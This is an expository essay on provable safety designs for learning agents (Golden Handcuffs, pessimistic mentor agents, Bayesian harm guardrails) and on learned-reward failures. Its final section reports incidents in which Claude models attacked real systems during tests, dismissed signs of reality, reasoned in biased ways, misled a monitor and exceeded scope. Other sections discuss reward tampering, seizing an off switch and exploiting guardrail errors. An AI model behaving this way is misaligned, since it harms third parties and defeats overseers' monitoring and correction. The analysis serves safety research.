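Kosoy's limit on the chance of ever entering a trap was a more useful safety assurance than the accompanying regret bound. Two other designs aim for that kind of guarantee directly. Both use a Bayesian prior and posterior, but neither derives its safety guarantee from a regret bound.

### An agent with too much to lose

Golden handcuffs are benefits that an employee would forfeit by leaving a job. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, put a learning agent in a similar position. They start with a Bayes-optimal agent that, like AIXI, has a universal simplicity prior. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes environments where a reward can be as low as $-L$, for some large number $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell,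 a great deal to lose.

The warehouse robot's shortcut would raise its reward from 0.90 to 0.92 per step. Suppose the robot now gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that taking the shortcut brings the lowest possible reward forever. If the lowest reward is 0, the hypothesis hardly changes the shortcut's expected reward, and the robot takes the shortcut. If the lowest reward is minus one billion, the hypothesis lowers the expected reward by about 1,000 per step, and the robot avoids the shortcut.

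An agent this cautious would learn nothing new by itself, so it works with one or more mentors. Let $V_\xi^*$ be the highest discounted reward that the agent can expect under its current beliefs $\xi$. Three rules determine who acts at step $t$:

1. If $V_\xi^*$ is $-1$ or lower, a mentor takes the action.
2. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for the next $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
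3. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. Ebtekar and Cohen call this the optimising policy.

The first rule is for safety and the second is for exploration. With $\gamma=0.99$, the chance of an exploratory takeover at step one million is 1%, and each takeover lasts about 230 steps. The mentors are therefore in control about 70% of the time. By step $10^{12}$, this falls to about 4%.

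### Never the first to trigger an event

Let $E$ be an event that some program can recognise from the history up to and including the latest action, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimising policy is never the first to trigger $E$. Either a mentor triggers it first or it never happens. The designers don't have to write the program, or even know which event they are worried about. They only need an upper limit on how long the program would be.

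The proof uses the hypotheses that make Bayesian agents paranoid. Consider any hypothesis that fits the data so far, and suppose $E$ has not happened yet.

1. The prior also contains a twin of this hypothesis, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives a reward of $-L$ forever afterwards.
2. Describing the twin takes only the recognising program and a fixed number of extra bits, $c$. Its prior weight is therefore about $2^{-(K(E)+c)}$ times that of the original.
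3. Until $E$ happens, the two predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them. Every hypothesis that fits the data has such a twin, so the agent always gives a probability of at least about $2^{-(K(E)+c)}$ to the possibility that $E$ brings ruin.
4. An action that triggers $E$ therefore has an expected value of at most about $1-(L+1)\,2^{-(K(E)+c)}$. If $L$ is large enough, this is below $-1$.
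5. If the agent has a better action, it takes that one. If it has none, $V_\xi^*$ is below $-1$ and a mentor acts.

For example, if $K(E)+c$ is 20 and $L$ is $2^{30}$, the agent assigns ruin a probability of about one in a million, and triggering $E$ has an expected value of at most $-1{,}023$.

This argument holds for every possible history from the first step, not just on average over environments and chance outcomes. The true environment doesn't have to be in the hypothesis class, because a universal prior gives some probability to every finite history. The prior does have to give enough weight to the false hypothesis that $E$ brings ruin, but the designer can ensure this when choosing the prior.

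A mentor who triggers $E$ without disaster refutes the hypothesis that its first occurrence brings ruin, but "the second occurrence brings ruin" is only slightly longer to describe. The optimising policy can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)\;>\;L\cdot2^{-(K(E)+C)}$$

If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum, mentors have to cause at least the first 37 occurrences.

The theorem is weaker for harm that nobody can recognise at the moment of acting. Suppose the robot has crossed a storeroom a thousand times while the floor weakened unnoticed. Nothing in its history distinguishes the trip on which the floor collapses from the earlier ones. "The floor has just collapsed" is a simple event, but a program can detect it only from the next observation. For such events, the theorem guarantees that a mentor takes over immediately afterwards. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor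 could then take precautions or shut the agent down. That would help if the agent had just begun to tamper with its reward, but it would not undo the floor's collapse.

### What the penalty costs

For the agent's performance there is a separate theorem, which does assume that the true environment $\mu$ has a positive prior weight $w(\mu)$. At each step, let the shortfall be how much more discounted reward the best mentor could expect from the agent's current position than the agent can, or zero if the agent does at least as well. Counting only mentors whom the agent selects with probability at least $\epsilon$, the expected sum of squared shortfalls over $T$ steps is at most

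$$\Big(\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}+6(L+1)^2+\frac{\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)}\Big)\,T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly with $T$. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure ignores past damage, so a low shortfall would say little about safety without the other theorem.

The bound grows with the square of $L$. With one mentor, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, and $L = 2^{30}$, the bound is about $3\times10^{20}\,T^{2/3}$. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$. The bound is therefore vacuous until $T$ exceeds it, which takes about $3.5\times10^{61}$ steps, or about $10^{45}$ years at a billion steps per second.

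A larger $L$ also means more interruptions. For a 100-bit environment, the total probability that the agent ever gives to a negative reward on the next step, summed over its whole life, is at most 69 on average. The first rule applies only when negative rewards in the near future have a combined probability of at least about $1/L$. From this, Ebtekar and Cohen show that the rule applies at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}$ times on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, the figures are:

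| Penalty $L$ | Largest $K(E)+C$ covered | Limit on expected safety handovers | Steps until the performance bound isn't vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 10 bits | 7.1 million | $2.7\times10^{25}$ |
| $2^{20}$ | 20 bits | 7.3 billion | $3.0\times10^{43}$ |
| $2^{30}$ | 30 bits | 7.4 trillion | $3.5\times10^{61}$ |

Thirty bits can't store even four characters of ordinary text. A program that recognised a serious injury in a robot's camera data would surely take thousands of bits, even before adding $C$. Each extra bit doubles $L$ and multiplies the number of steps in the last column by 64.

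These are upper limits, so a real agent might match its mentors much sooner. But the two theorems together allow an agent that is safe from the first step and useless for $10^{61}$ steps. Unlike in the earlier calculations from regret bounds alone, a heavier penalty improves safety here, because the safety theorem doesn't depend on the regret bound that the penalty ruins.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits of the design. Nobody can compute a universal prior, so the agent remains theoretical until someone finds a good approximation. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never bring about a simple event, such as the first cure of some disease, if that requires skills no mentor has. Braver mentors would let it do more, but the safety guarantee is only as good as the mentors, who may have to take over in a situation that the optimising policy created. The agent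 might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then overrides the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### The earlier pessimistic agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent simplifies the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That earlier agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until they cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. With $\beta=0.95$, the hypotheses it ignores together hold at most 5% of the posterior.

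To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates the value that model would achieve in that environment. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

For any event $E$ that a program can recognise within a set amount of time and memory, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

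$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $c_E$ is the prior weight of the true environment's ruinous twin, divided by that of the true environment. The agent avoids $E$ as long as the twin is among the hypotheses it keeps. The twin's posterior stays at $c_E$ times that of the truth until $E$ happens, and the martingale argument for posterior probabilities shows that the truth seldom loses much of its weight.

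This bound depends on the complexity of both the whole environment and the event. If the environment takes 100 bits to describe and the twin another 20, a failure probability of 1% requires $\beta$ to be within about $10^{-38}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true environment has a high posterior probability when the agent takes over. The Golden Handcuffs agent needs no such preparation for its safety theorem, which has no failure probability. It also allows several mentors and has a proven rate of learning. Cohen and Hutter prove only that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its requests for help become rare.

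*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post with the same title as the paper, gives a more intuitive case for pessimism. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the second hypothesis is likely enough, an ordinary agent might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still considers the first hypothesis plausible expects a low reward from seizing it, so it keeps the operators satisfied instead. The post argues that this would take much less pessimism than the theorem requires.

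But the post also concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than its mentor. In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah doubted that any method without knowledge of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. The figures for the Golden Handcuffs agent support that doubt, because a method that guards against every simple event has to guard against a huge number of harmless ones.

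An agent can also avoid unprecedented events without behaving like the mentor. Suppose a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" with reward 1 and "tails" with reward 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer could therefore eventually tell it apart from the mentor, even though each of its actions has plenty of precedents. The change is an improvement here, but a harmful change could be just as gradual.

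### Checking one action at a time

The second design uses the worst case among plausible hypotheses in a guardrail rather than an agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action before another system takes it. The guardrail calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action causes harm, and blocks the action if the limit is above some threshold.

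Each hypothesis has to include a probability of harm for every action. The obvious guardrail, which averages these probabilities over the posterior, can allow an action whose actual risk is far above the guardrail's threshold. Suppose a robot about to enter an unfamiliar storeroom gives a probability of 95% to the floor being sound, in which case the risk of collapse is 0.1%, and 5% to the floor being weak, in which case the risk is 50%. The average risk is 2.6%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would let the robot in. If the floor is weak, the actual risk is 50%, ten times the threshold.

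The first result applies to data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the risk it predicts, and adopts the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.00095 for a sound floor and 0.025 for a weak one, so the guardrail adopts the weak-floor hypothesis and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, the adopted hypothesis always predicts at least as much risk as the true one. This is because the true hypothesis then has the highest posterior, so any other hypothesis can have a larger product only if it predicts more risk.

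Nobody can tell when there is enough data, though. The door sensor from before gives warnings on 10% of steps if the floor is sound and 50% if it is weak. After six steps in a row without a warning, the guardrail switches to the hypothesis that the floor is sound. If the floor is weak, the risk estimate is now far too low, and the theorem guarantees only that such errors stop eventually. The theorem also requires all the hypotheses to make different predictions about the data.

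The second result allows data of any kind, including data that depend on the agent's earlier actions. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The martingale argument shows that its posterior stays above $\delta p$ forever, with probability at least $1-\delta$. So the guardrail keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable hypotheses. If $\alpha<\delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

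$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{truth})\;\le\;\max_{\text{hypotheses kept}}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{hypothesis})$$

at every step and for every action. Since the limit holds for all actions at once, an agent can't get around it by searching for an action where it fails.

Suppose the storeroom floor is weak, so $p$ is 0.05, and the designer accepts a $\delta$ of 1%. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. Starting from the same beliefs, the guardrail now blocks the robot until it has seen eight steps in a row without a warning, or a longer sequence with equally strong evidence. A weak floor has at most a 1% chance of ever producing such evidence.

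Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker upper limit, which is easier to approximate because it doesn't require a list of hypotheses to keep. This limit is the largest product of posterior and risk, divided by $\delta p$. Before any sensor readings, it equals 0.025/0.0005, or 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The stronger result still depends heavily on the prior. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below about $10^{-32}$. The guardrail then blocks an action if any hypothesis with a posterior above $\alpha$ predicts disaster. With a simplicity prior, some short hypothesis will predict disaster from almost anything new, just as it does for the Golden Handcuffs agent. The designer also has to know a lower bound on $p$ to choose $\alpha$.

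### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that can explode. Each arm has ten known features, each 0 or 1. A hidden pattern also consists of ten zeros and ones, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions where both the arm and the pattern have a 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible patterns and tends to choose arms with a higher expected reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each comparison used 10,000 episodes.

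A guardrail given the true pattern prevented nearly all explosions when it blocked actions with even a small risk. When it allowed risks of up to 10%, explosions were common. This is expected, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing an explosion. To keep the total risk over a 25-step episode below 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.04%. Over a million steps, it would have to be about one in 100 million.

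Averaging over the posterior worked well with a strict threshold and led to frequent explosions with a loose one. The guardrail for general data blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it sometimes did slightly better than averaging and sometimes slightly worse. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions were false here, was about as cautious as the general-data guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

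The true pattern's prior probability is 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing if $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. In practice, for larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but most of these overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When the true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it. A designer who looked only at how often the limit held would have missed these underestimates, which were the most important failures.

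I take this as evidence that the theorem is correct but its guarantee is restrictive, not that the guardrail beats simpler methods. This bandit has only 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and a computer can check them all. Even in this simple case, the setting with the strongest guarantee let the agent do little.

### Harm, and the record of harm

A guardrail learns about harm from recorded data. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred or when the system has *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two. If the recording fails, the data fit the second hypothesis better, so the posterior moves away from the first, which is the one the designer intended.

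If $\alpha$ is small, the guardrail will, with high probability, keep both hypotheses until the first failure. If the intended hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A successful attempt may remove this protection.

Most of the open problems that Bengio and colleagues list concern turning these theorems into a working guardrail. Exact posteriors are intractable for rich hypothesis classes, and finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis requires solving another hard search problem before every action. They hope to train neural networks to approximate both. But the approximations will have errors, which the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit. The theorem's guarantee for all actions at once would then no longer apply.

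A complete hypothesis about the world may also be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong with a plan. Infra-Bayesianism has a similar aim and uses hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. Bengio and colleagues also want designers to be able to describe harm in ordinary language, with its ambiguity represented as uncertainty over several formal meanings. They have no bound on overcaution, because a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

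### What replaces the average

A Bayesian regret bound averages over possible environments and over luck. The two designs remove these averages in different ways.

| | Bayesian regret bound | Golden Handcuffs safety theorem | Harm bound for general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Total lost reward | First occurrences of an event | Probability of harm from each action |
| Average over environments | Yes | No | No |
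| Allowance for bad luck | Averages over all runs | None | Can fail with probability $\delta$ |
| Truth must be in the class | Yes | No, only for the performance theorem | Yes |
| How harm enters | Through the reward | A short program could recognise it | Every hypothesis gives its probability |
| Inference required | Exact posterior or samples from it | Exact universal prior, which is incomputable | Exact posterior and a search through it |

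On the panel with two buttons, every policy that presses one has a Bayesian regret of half the attainable reward. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, pressing a button for the first time is a simple new event, so the mentor makes the first press if $L$ is large enough. The guardrail blocks both buttons because either one plausibly leads to Hell. This would be right if waiting were safe, but on this panel waiting also leads to Hell. A guardrail can only choose between the proposed action and a default, so someone has to make sure the default is safe.

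*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same programme, makes this condition explicit. It describes a system that answers questions by estimating Bayesian posterior probabilities. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much more likely a harmful event specified by the designers would be than if the system gave no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. The paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and leaves cases where it isn't for separate analysis.

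Its safety theorem also measures harm differently from the bounds of 2024. It limits the chance that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous according to the exact posterior, and the paper treats whether that posterior reflects the real hazards as a separate question. The theorem therefore relies on an average over hypotheses again. In the storeroom, the exact posterior gives a risk of 2.6%. A predictor that gives this figure represents the posterior accurately, but the robot still has a 50% chance of falling through the floor if the floor is weak.

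The paper also separates the risk of one answer from the risk of a whole deployment, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. It assumes that the total risk stays within the limit when the predictor matches the exact posterior. For a deployment of fixed length, it suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers. If the budget is 1% and the system gives a billion answers, each may add only about one in 100 billion to the probability of harm, and the guardrail's estimates would have to be accurate enough to detect increases that small.

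## Applying the bounds to trained AI systems

Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the posterior that their guardrails need. Developers trained most of today's networks to do something else, such as predict text or earn reward, without listing hypotheses or choosing a prior. It isn't obvious which Bayesian regret bound, if any, applies to such a system.

### Whether a neural network has a prior

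Kosoy thinks that any reinforcement learning algorithm worth the name has Bayesian regret that goes to zero in the long run for some natural prior, including deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Researchers can't yet describe the right prior or how fast regret shrinks. As a lead, Kosoy points to a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a three-layer network trained on fixed data can learn anything that a similar network with smooth enough units could express. This gives some idea of the trained network's hypothesis class.

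This can be true even if nothing in the network looks like a posterior. The Bayesian agent is a benchmark. Theorists can work out what an agent with a given prior would achieve, and then how far a practical algorithm falls short.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that it is safe to treat future systems as roughly Bayesian. Deep Q-learning, for example, trains a network to predict how much reward each action will lead to, and nothing in it resembles reweighting a list of hypotheses. Byrnes also worries about where good hypotheses come from. An algorithm that only reweights a list has no goals that could conflict with its designers' goals, but Byrnes expects it to stay far below human level because it can't invent new concepts. To invent them, a system would have to choose what to think about and be rewarded for useful thoughts. Such a system might conclude that it would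 understand more if nobody could switch it off.

The two positions are logically compatible. If someone proves that a system has low regret on an objective that heavily penalizes seizing the off switch, then it rarely seizes the switch, whatever happens inside it. Byrnes objects that nobody will be able to prove this for a powerful system without first solving the problem of unwanted goals. If some systems of a given type develop such goals and do badly as a result, no theorem can give a good regret bound for all systems of that type, so the proof would have to use whatever feature prevents the problem. That seems right, and it means the familiar proofs for posterior sampling are a poor guide to how hard the problem is for trained systems.

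Even if Kosoy is right that there is a natural prior under which Bayesian regret is low, we could not use this to certify anything until someone identified the prior, because the bound on regret in the actual environment depends on how much weight the prior gives that environment. The claim would be trivial if the prior did not have to be natural, since any computable policy, however reckless, has Bayesian regret close to zero under a dogmatic enough prior.

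Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the distribution themselves. They can run the trained system in many test environments and average its regret, which estimates its Bayesian regret over the test distribution without any theory of how the network works. If the system fails in none of 10,000 environments, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about 0.03% of environments drawn from the same distribution. This bound may not apply to the actual environment, which may come from a different distribution.

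### A sequence model as the prior

The tasks a network was trained on can also supply the prior that it uses to explore. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for bandits. In one example, a website must learn which of today's articles readers like. It uses headlines and click records from many earlier articles to train a *sequence model*, a network that predicts the next outcome from the ones before it. The model predicts whether the next reader will click, given the headline and the clicks so far.

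Picture a table with a row for each article and a column for each reader. Each entry records whether that reader would click on that article. The website sees only one entry per column, because it shows each reader one article. To choose the next article, it does the following:

1. It fills in the missing entries one at a time, drawing each at random from the model's prediction given the headline and the entries already in that row, both real and imagined.
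2. It shows the reader the article whose row has the highest average.
3. It discards the imagined entries and records whether the reader clicked.

If the model's predictions are exactly right, then given the data, the imagined table has the same distribution as the real one. The probability that the website shows an article therefore equals the posterior probability that the article is the best. This is posterior sampling, even though nobody has specified a prior over click rates.

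The model needs to base each imagined outcome on the earlier ones, so that the variation between imagined averages shows how much is left to learn. Compare a fair coin with a coin that has the same face on both sides, when we don't know which face. The next toss of either coin has a 50% chance of being heads. But if the first imagined toss of the second coin is heads, all its later tosses must be heads too, while the fair coin's average stays near one half. Cai and colleagues also tested simpler methods. If the website chooses an article by imagining one click outcome for each, it never stops exploring at random, so regret grows in proportion to the number of readers. If it averages many independent predictions of the next click, the variation disappears, so it never explores on purpose.

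Let $\ell(p)$ be the total log loss that a model $p$ can expect when predicting all $T$ outcomes for one action. Write $\hat p$ for the trained model and $p^*$ for the true distribution. The regret per step is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{2}\big[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big]}$$

The first term is the information-ratio bound for exact posterior sampling. The second penalizes the model's *excess loss*, which is how much worse it predicts than a perfect model would.

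To prove this, Cai and colleagues compare the real world with a simulated one in which outcomes come from the trained model. The model is correct by definition in the simulated world, so the first term bounds the regret there. The relative entropy between the real and simulated tables is $|\mathcal{A}|$ times the excess loss, whatever order the entries are revealed in. The agent's choices therefore can't increase the mismatch, and a standard inequality uses it to bound the difference in regret between the two worlds. This is an advance because results on learning from recorded data usually require those data to resemble what the agent will see when it acts. The theorem instead assumes that actions are independent of each other and that the order of outcomes doesn't matter.

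The penalty is very sensitive to small errors. With ten articles and 500 readers, the first term is 0.15, and the penalty is as follows:

| Excess loss over 500 predictions (nats) | Excess loss per prediction | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $4\times10^{-4}$ | 1 (vacuous) |
| 0.002 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 |
| 0.00002 | $4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.01 |

Developers can measure the trained model's loss on new data, but they don't know what loss a perfect model would have, so they usually can't calculate the penalty. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, a follow-up by the same researchers, doesn't specify when training can make the excess loss small, because existing theory for neural networks would require unrealistic conditions. The result reduces a hard exploration problem to a familiar prediction problem, but it doesn't show that a trained model predicts well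 enough.

### Why experience may not remove the penalty

The penalty doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, because an agent gets no data about an action it never tries. Suppose one new drug in ten is good, but the doctor's model gives this a probability of one in 100 million. In a run of a million patients, there is a 99% chance that the doctor never tries the new drug. The average regret is about 0.04 cures per patient, and it is as high for the last patient as for the first. Yet the model's excess loss for the new drug is only about 1.5 nats in total. Spread over a million predictions, that would be almost impossible to notice in a test of accuracy.

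With this model, a doctor who treated enough patients would try the drug. But a run ten times as long has the same regret per patient if the model's probability is ten times smaller, and the smaller probability adds only 0.23 nats to the excess loss. Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind. They point out that it doesn't contradict the usual theorems for posterior sampling, which hold the problem fixed as the run gets longer, while here the hardest problem changes with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues had found a penalty per step that grows with the length of the run. By measuring the error in relative entropy, Cai and colleagues get one that neither grows nor shrinks.

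A good model is useful because it lets an agent ignore unpromising actions. Suppose a website has 1,000 articles and 10,000 readers, and judging by the headlines, only 20 articles have more than a one in 10,000 chance of being the best. A second theorem by Cai and colleagues then lowers the regret bound for an accurate model from 0.59 to 0.18 per reader. The website avoids testing the other 980 articles, but if the model is inaccurate, the best article may be among them.

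In experiments on artificial problems with ten actions, the trained model had almost the same regret as posterior sampling with the true prior. Cai and colleagues then used about 11,000 real news articles and a small language model that took the headlines as input. For 2,280 articles left out of training, the model's uncertainty intervals contained the true click rate as often as intended. Ensembles of 50 networks, a common way of estimating uncertainty, did much worse. The version that used headlines had the lowest regret, though only modestly lower than posterior sampling with a uniform prior. In the follow-up, which adds information about each reader, the method clearly beat three simpler ways of using the same model, and models that predicted better had lower regret.

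These experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold. The new tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, and the training data recorded outcomes for every action. The experiments don't test what happens when the world differs from the training distribution. The setting also excludes traps, because the table is fixed before the agent acts, so no choice can change a later entry. Markov decision processes, where actions have lasting effects, are left to future work.

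### What exact calculation would take

Even in a bandit, this method takes a lot of computation. To choose one of ten articles for a reader, the website in the experiments generated 500 imaginary clicks for each article. That takes 5,000 predictions per reader, or about 2.5 million for 500 readers. This is manageable with a small network, but Cai and colleagues expect the repeated generation to remain computationally intensive, and suggest training a second network to imitate the resulting decisions.

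Approximate posterior sampling also weakens the theorems. If the sampler draws from a distribution at total variation distance $\varepsilon$ from the posterior, the identity that turned regret into prediction error can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. The proof also assumes that the sample usually lies in the confidence set, which can add another error of up to $\varepsilon H$. For the warehouse robot, with 100 steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two errors can add as much as two units of regret per episode. The bound on average loss then never falls below 2%, however many episodes the robot completes.

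Exact sampling isn't enough in environments with traps, because the agent also has to plan which risks to take while it is uncertain. A brute-force planner has to consider every sequence of actions and observations, and with ten actions, two possible observations and 20 steps, there are about $10^{26}$ of them. Algorithms can avoid most of this work in special cases, but the general problem is NP-hard even if the designer can list every state and hypothesis. Kosoy notes that it is also NP-hard to decide whether an agent with a given prior could learn about the traps safely enough to achieve low regret.

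A trained network produces an action directly, without doing an exact planner's calculations. It may do so very well, but a theorem about the exact planner applies to the network only if someone can bound the difference between the two. Nobody has such a bound for large networks.

### Low regret on the wrong reward

Even if all of these problems were solved, the regret bound would still apply to whatever reward the agent receives, and that reward often comes from a trained model. Developers fit this *reward model* to predict human judgments, then train the system to score highly on it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a reward model with a low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret.

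We can see why both are true by looking at a single choice. Let $D(a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ appears, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on those data. If $\hat a$ is the action the model rates highest and $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{D(a^*),D(\hat a)\}}$$

because an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows a much larger error on an action that is rare in the data. The step is the same as dividing Bayesian regret by the prior probability of one environment.

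Suppose the warehouse robot can squeeze packages through a narrow gap, which breaks them out of view of any camera. This happens in 0.1% of the runs that people rated. The reward model gives these runs 1 instead of the correct 0, and correctly gives all other runs 0.5. Its average error is only 0.001. But a robot that maximizes the learned reward always uses the gap, so its true reward per run is 0.5 lower than for normal work. To guarantee a regret below 0.01 with so few examples of gap use, the average error would have to be below 0.00001.

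Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour, but the paper shows that similar problems remain. Suppose the robot originally uses the gap in 0.1% of runs, and the penalty is $\beta$ times the relative entropy between its new and original behaviour. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each action by $e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The robot then uses the gap in 13% of runs with $\beta=0.1$, and in 96% with $\beta=0.05$. A larger $\beta$ would prevent this, but would also limit any real improvement.

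In this example, a regret guarantee for the learned reward makes things worse, because the robot can achieve low regret on that reward only by finding the gap and using it almost all the time. A less effective learner might never have found it.

The agent may also be able to change the reward itself. Suppose the robot earns 0.9 per step for honest work but could overwrite the stored score so that it shows 1 forever. Working honestly would then have a regret of 0.1 per step under the stored score, or 100,000 over a million steps, so a low-regret agent would have to tamper. But tampering is a trap under the designers' intended goal, because the robot stops doing useful work and the designers can no longer use the score to correct it. Kosoy classes attacks on the user and corruption of the agent's inputs as traps for the same reason.

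Treating tampering as a trap helps only if regret is measured by the intended reward. The agent then can't learn from the stored score alone, because good work and high scores look the same in the data until someone tampers, as do harm and recorded harm. The agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor who never tampers.

### Models that discounted signs of the real world

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In several runs, the models saw signs that their surroundings were real, but treated those signs as part of a simulation and continued.

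This looks at first like a wrong prior, since someone gave the models a false description of the world and they gave it too much weight. Suppose an agent starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely in the real world. It takes about ten observations to reach even odds, and the agent may do damage before then. One of the models, an internal research model, behaved somewhat like this. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the record.

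The comparison fails for Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried Anthropic most. Researchers edited the record of its run to make it clearer that the environment was real, then let it continue. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places it wrote in its reasoning that the next step would work whether the system was real or simulated.

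A wrong prior doesn't explain why a model would need to be nearly certain that a system is real before it stops attacking it. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real system does harm worth 1,000. An agent that weighed the two would stop as soon as it put the probability that the system was real above 0.1%, so it would not attack even if it was 99% sure that everything was simulated. A model that needs near-certainty is giving very little weight to the harm or isn't making this comparison at all, and correcting its prior wouldn't fix either problem.

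The model's interpretation of the evidence also seems to have changed. Anthropic showed the same outputs to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to treat the outputs as evidence of a real system. The original model had spent hours on the exercise, so a strong prior could explain some of this difference. But a Bayesian agent with a strong prior would still recognise evidence against it, even if it concluded that the evidence wasn't yet strong enough. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

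Asking a model what its posterior was is not a reliable way to find out. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on what the models wrote. Analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The written reasoning also misled a monitoring system, which accepted that the surroundings were simulated and so would have missed the incident. A guardrail that takes its probabilities from the agent's own account would have the same weakness.

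Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so the false assumption does seem to have mattered here. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

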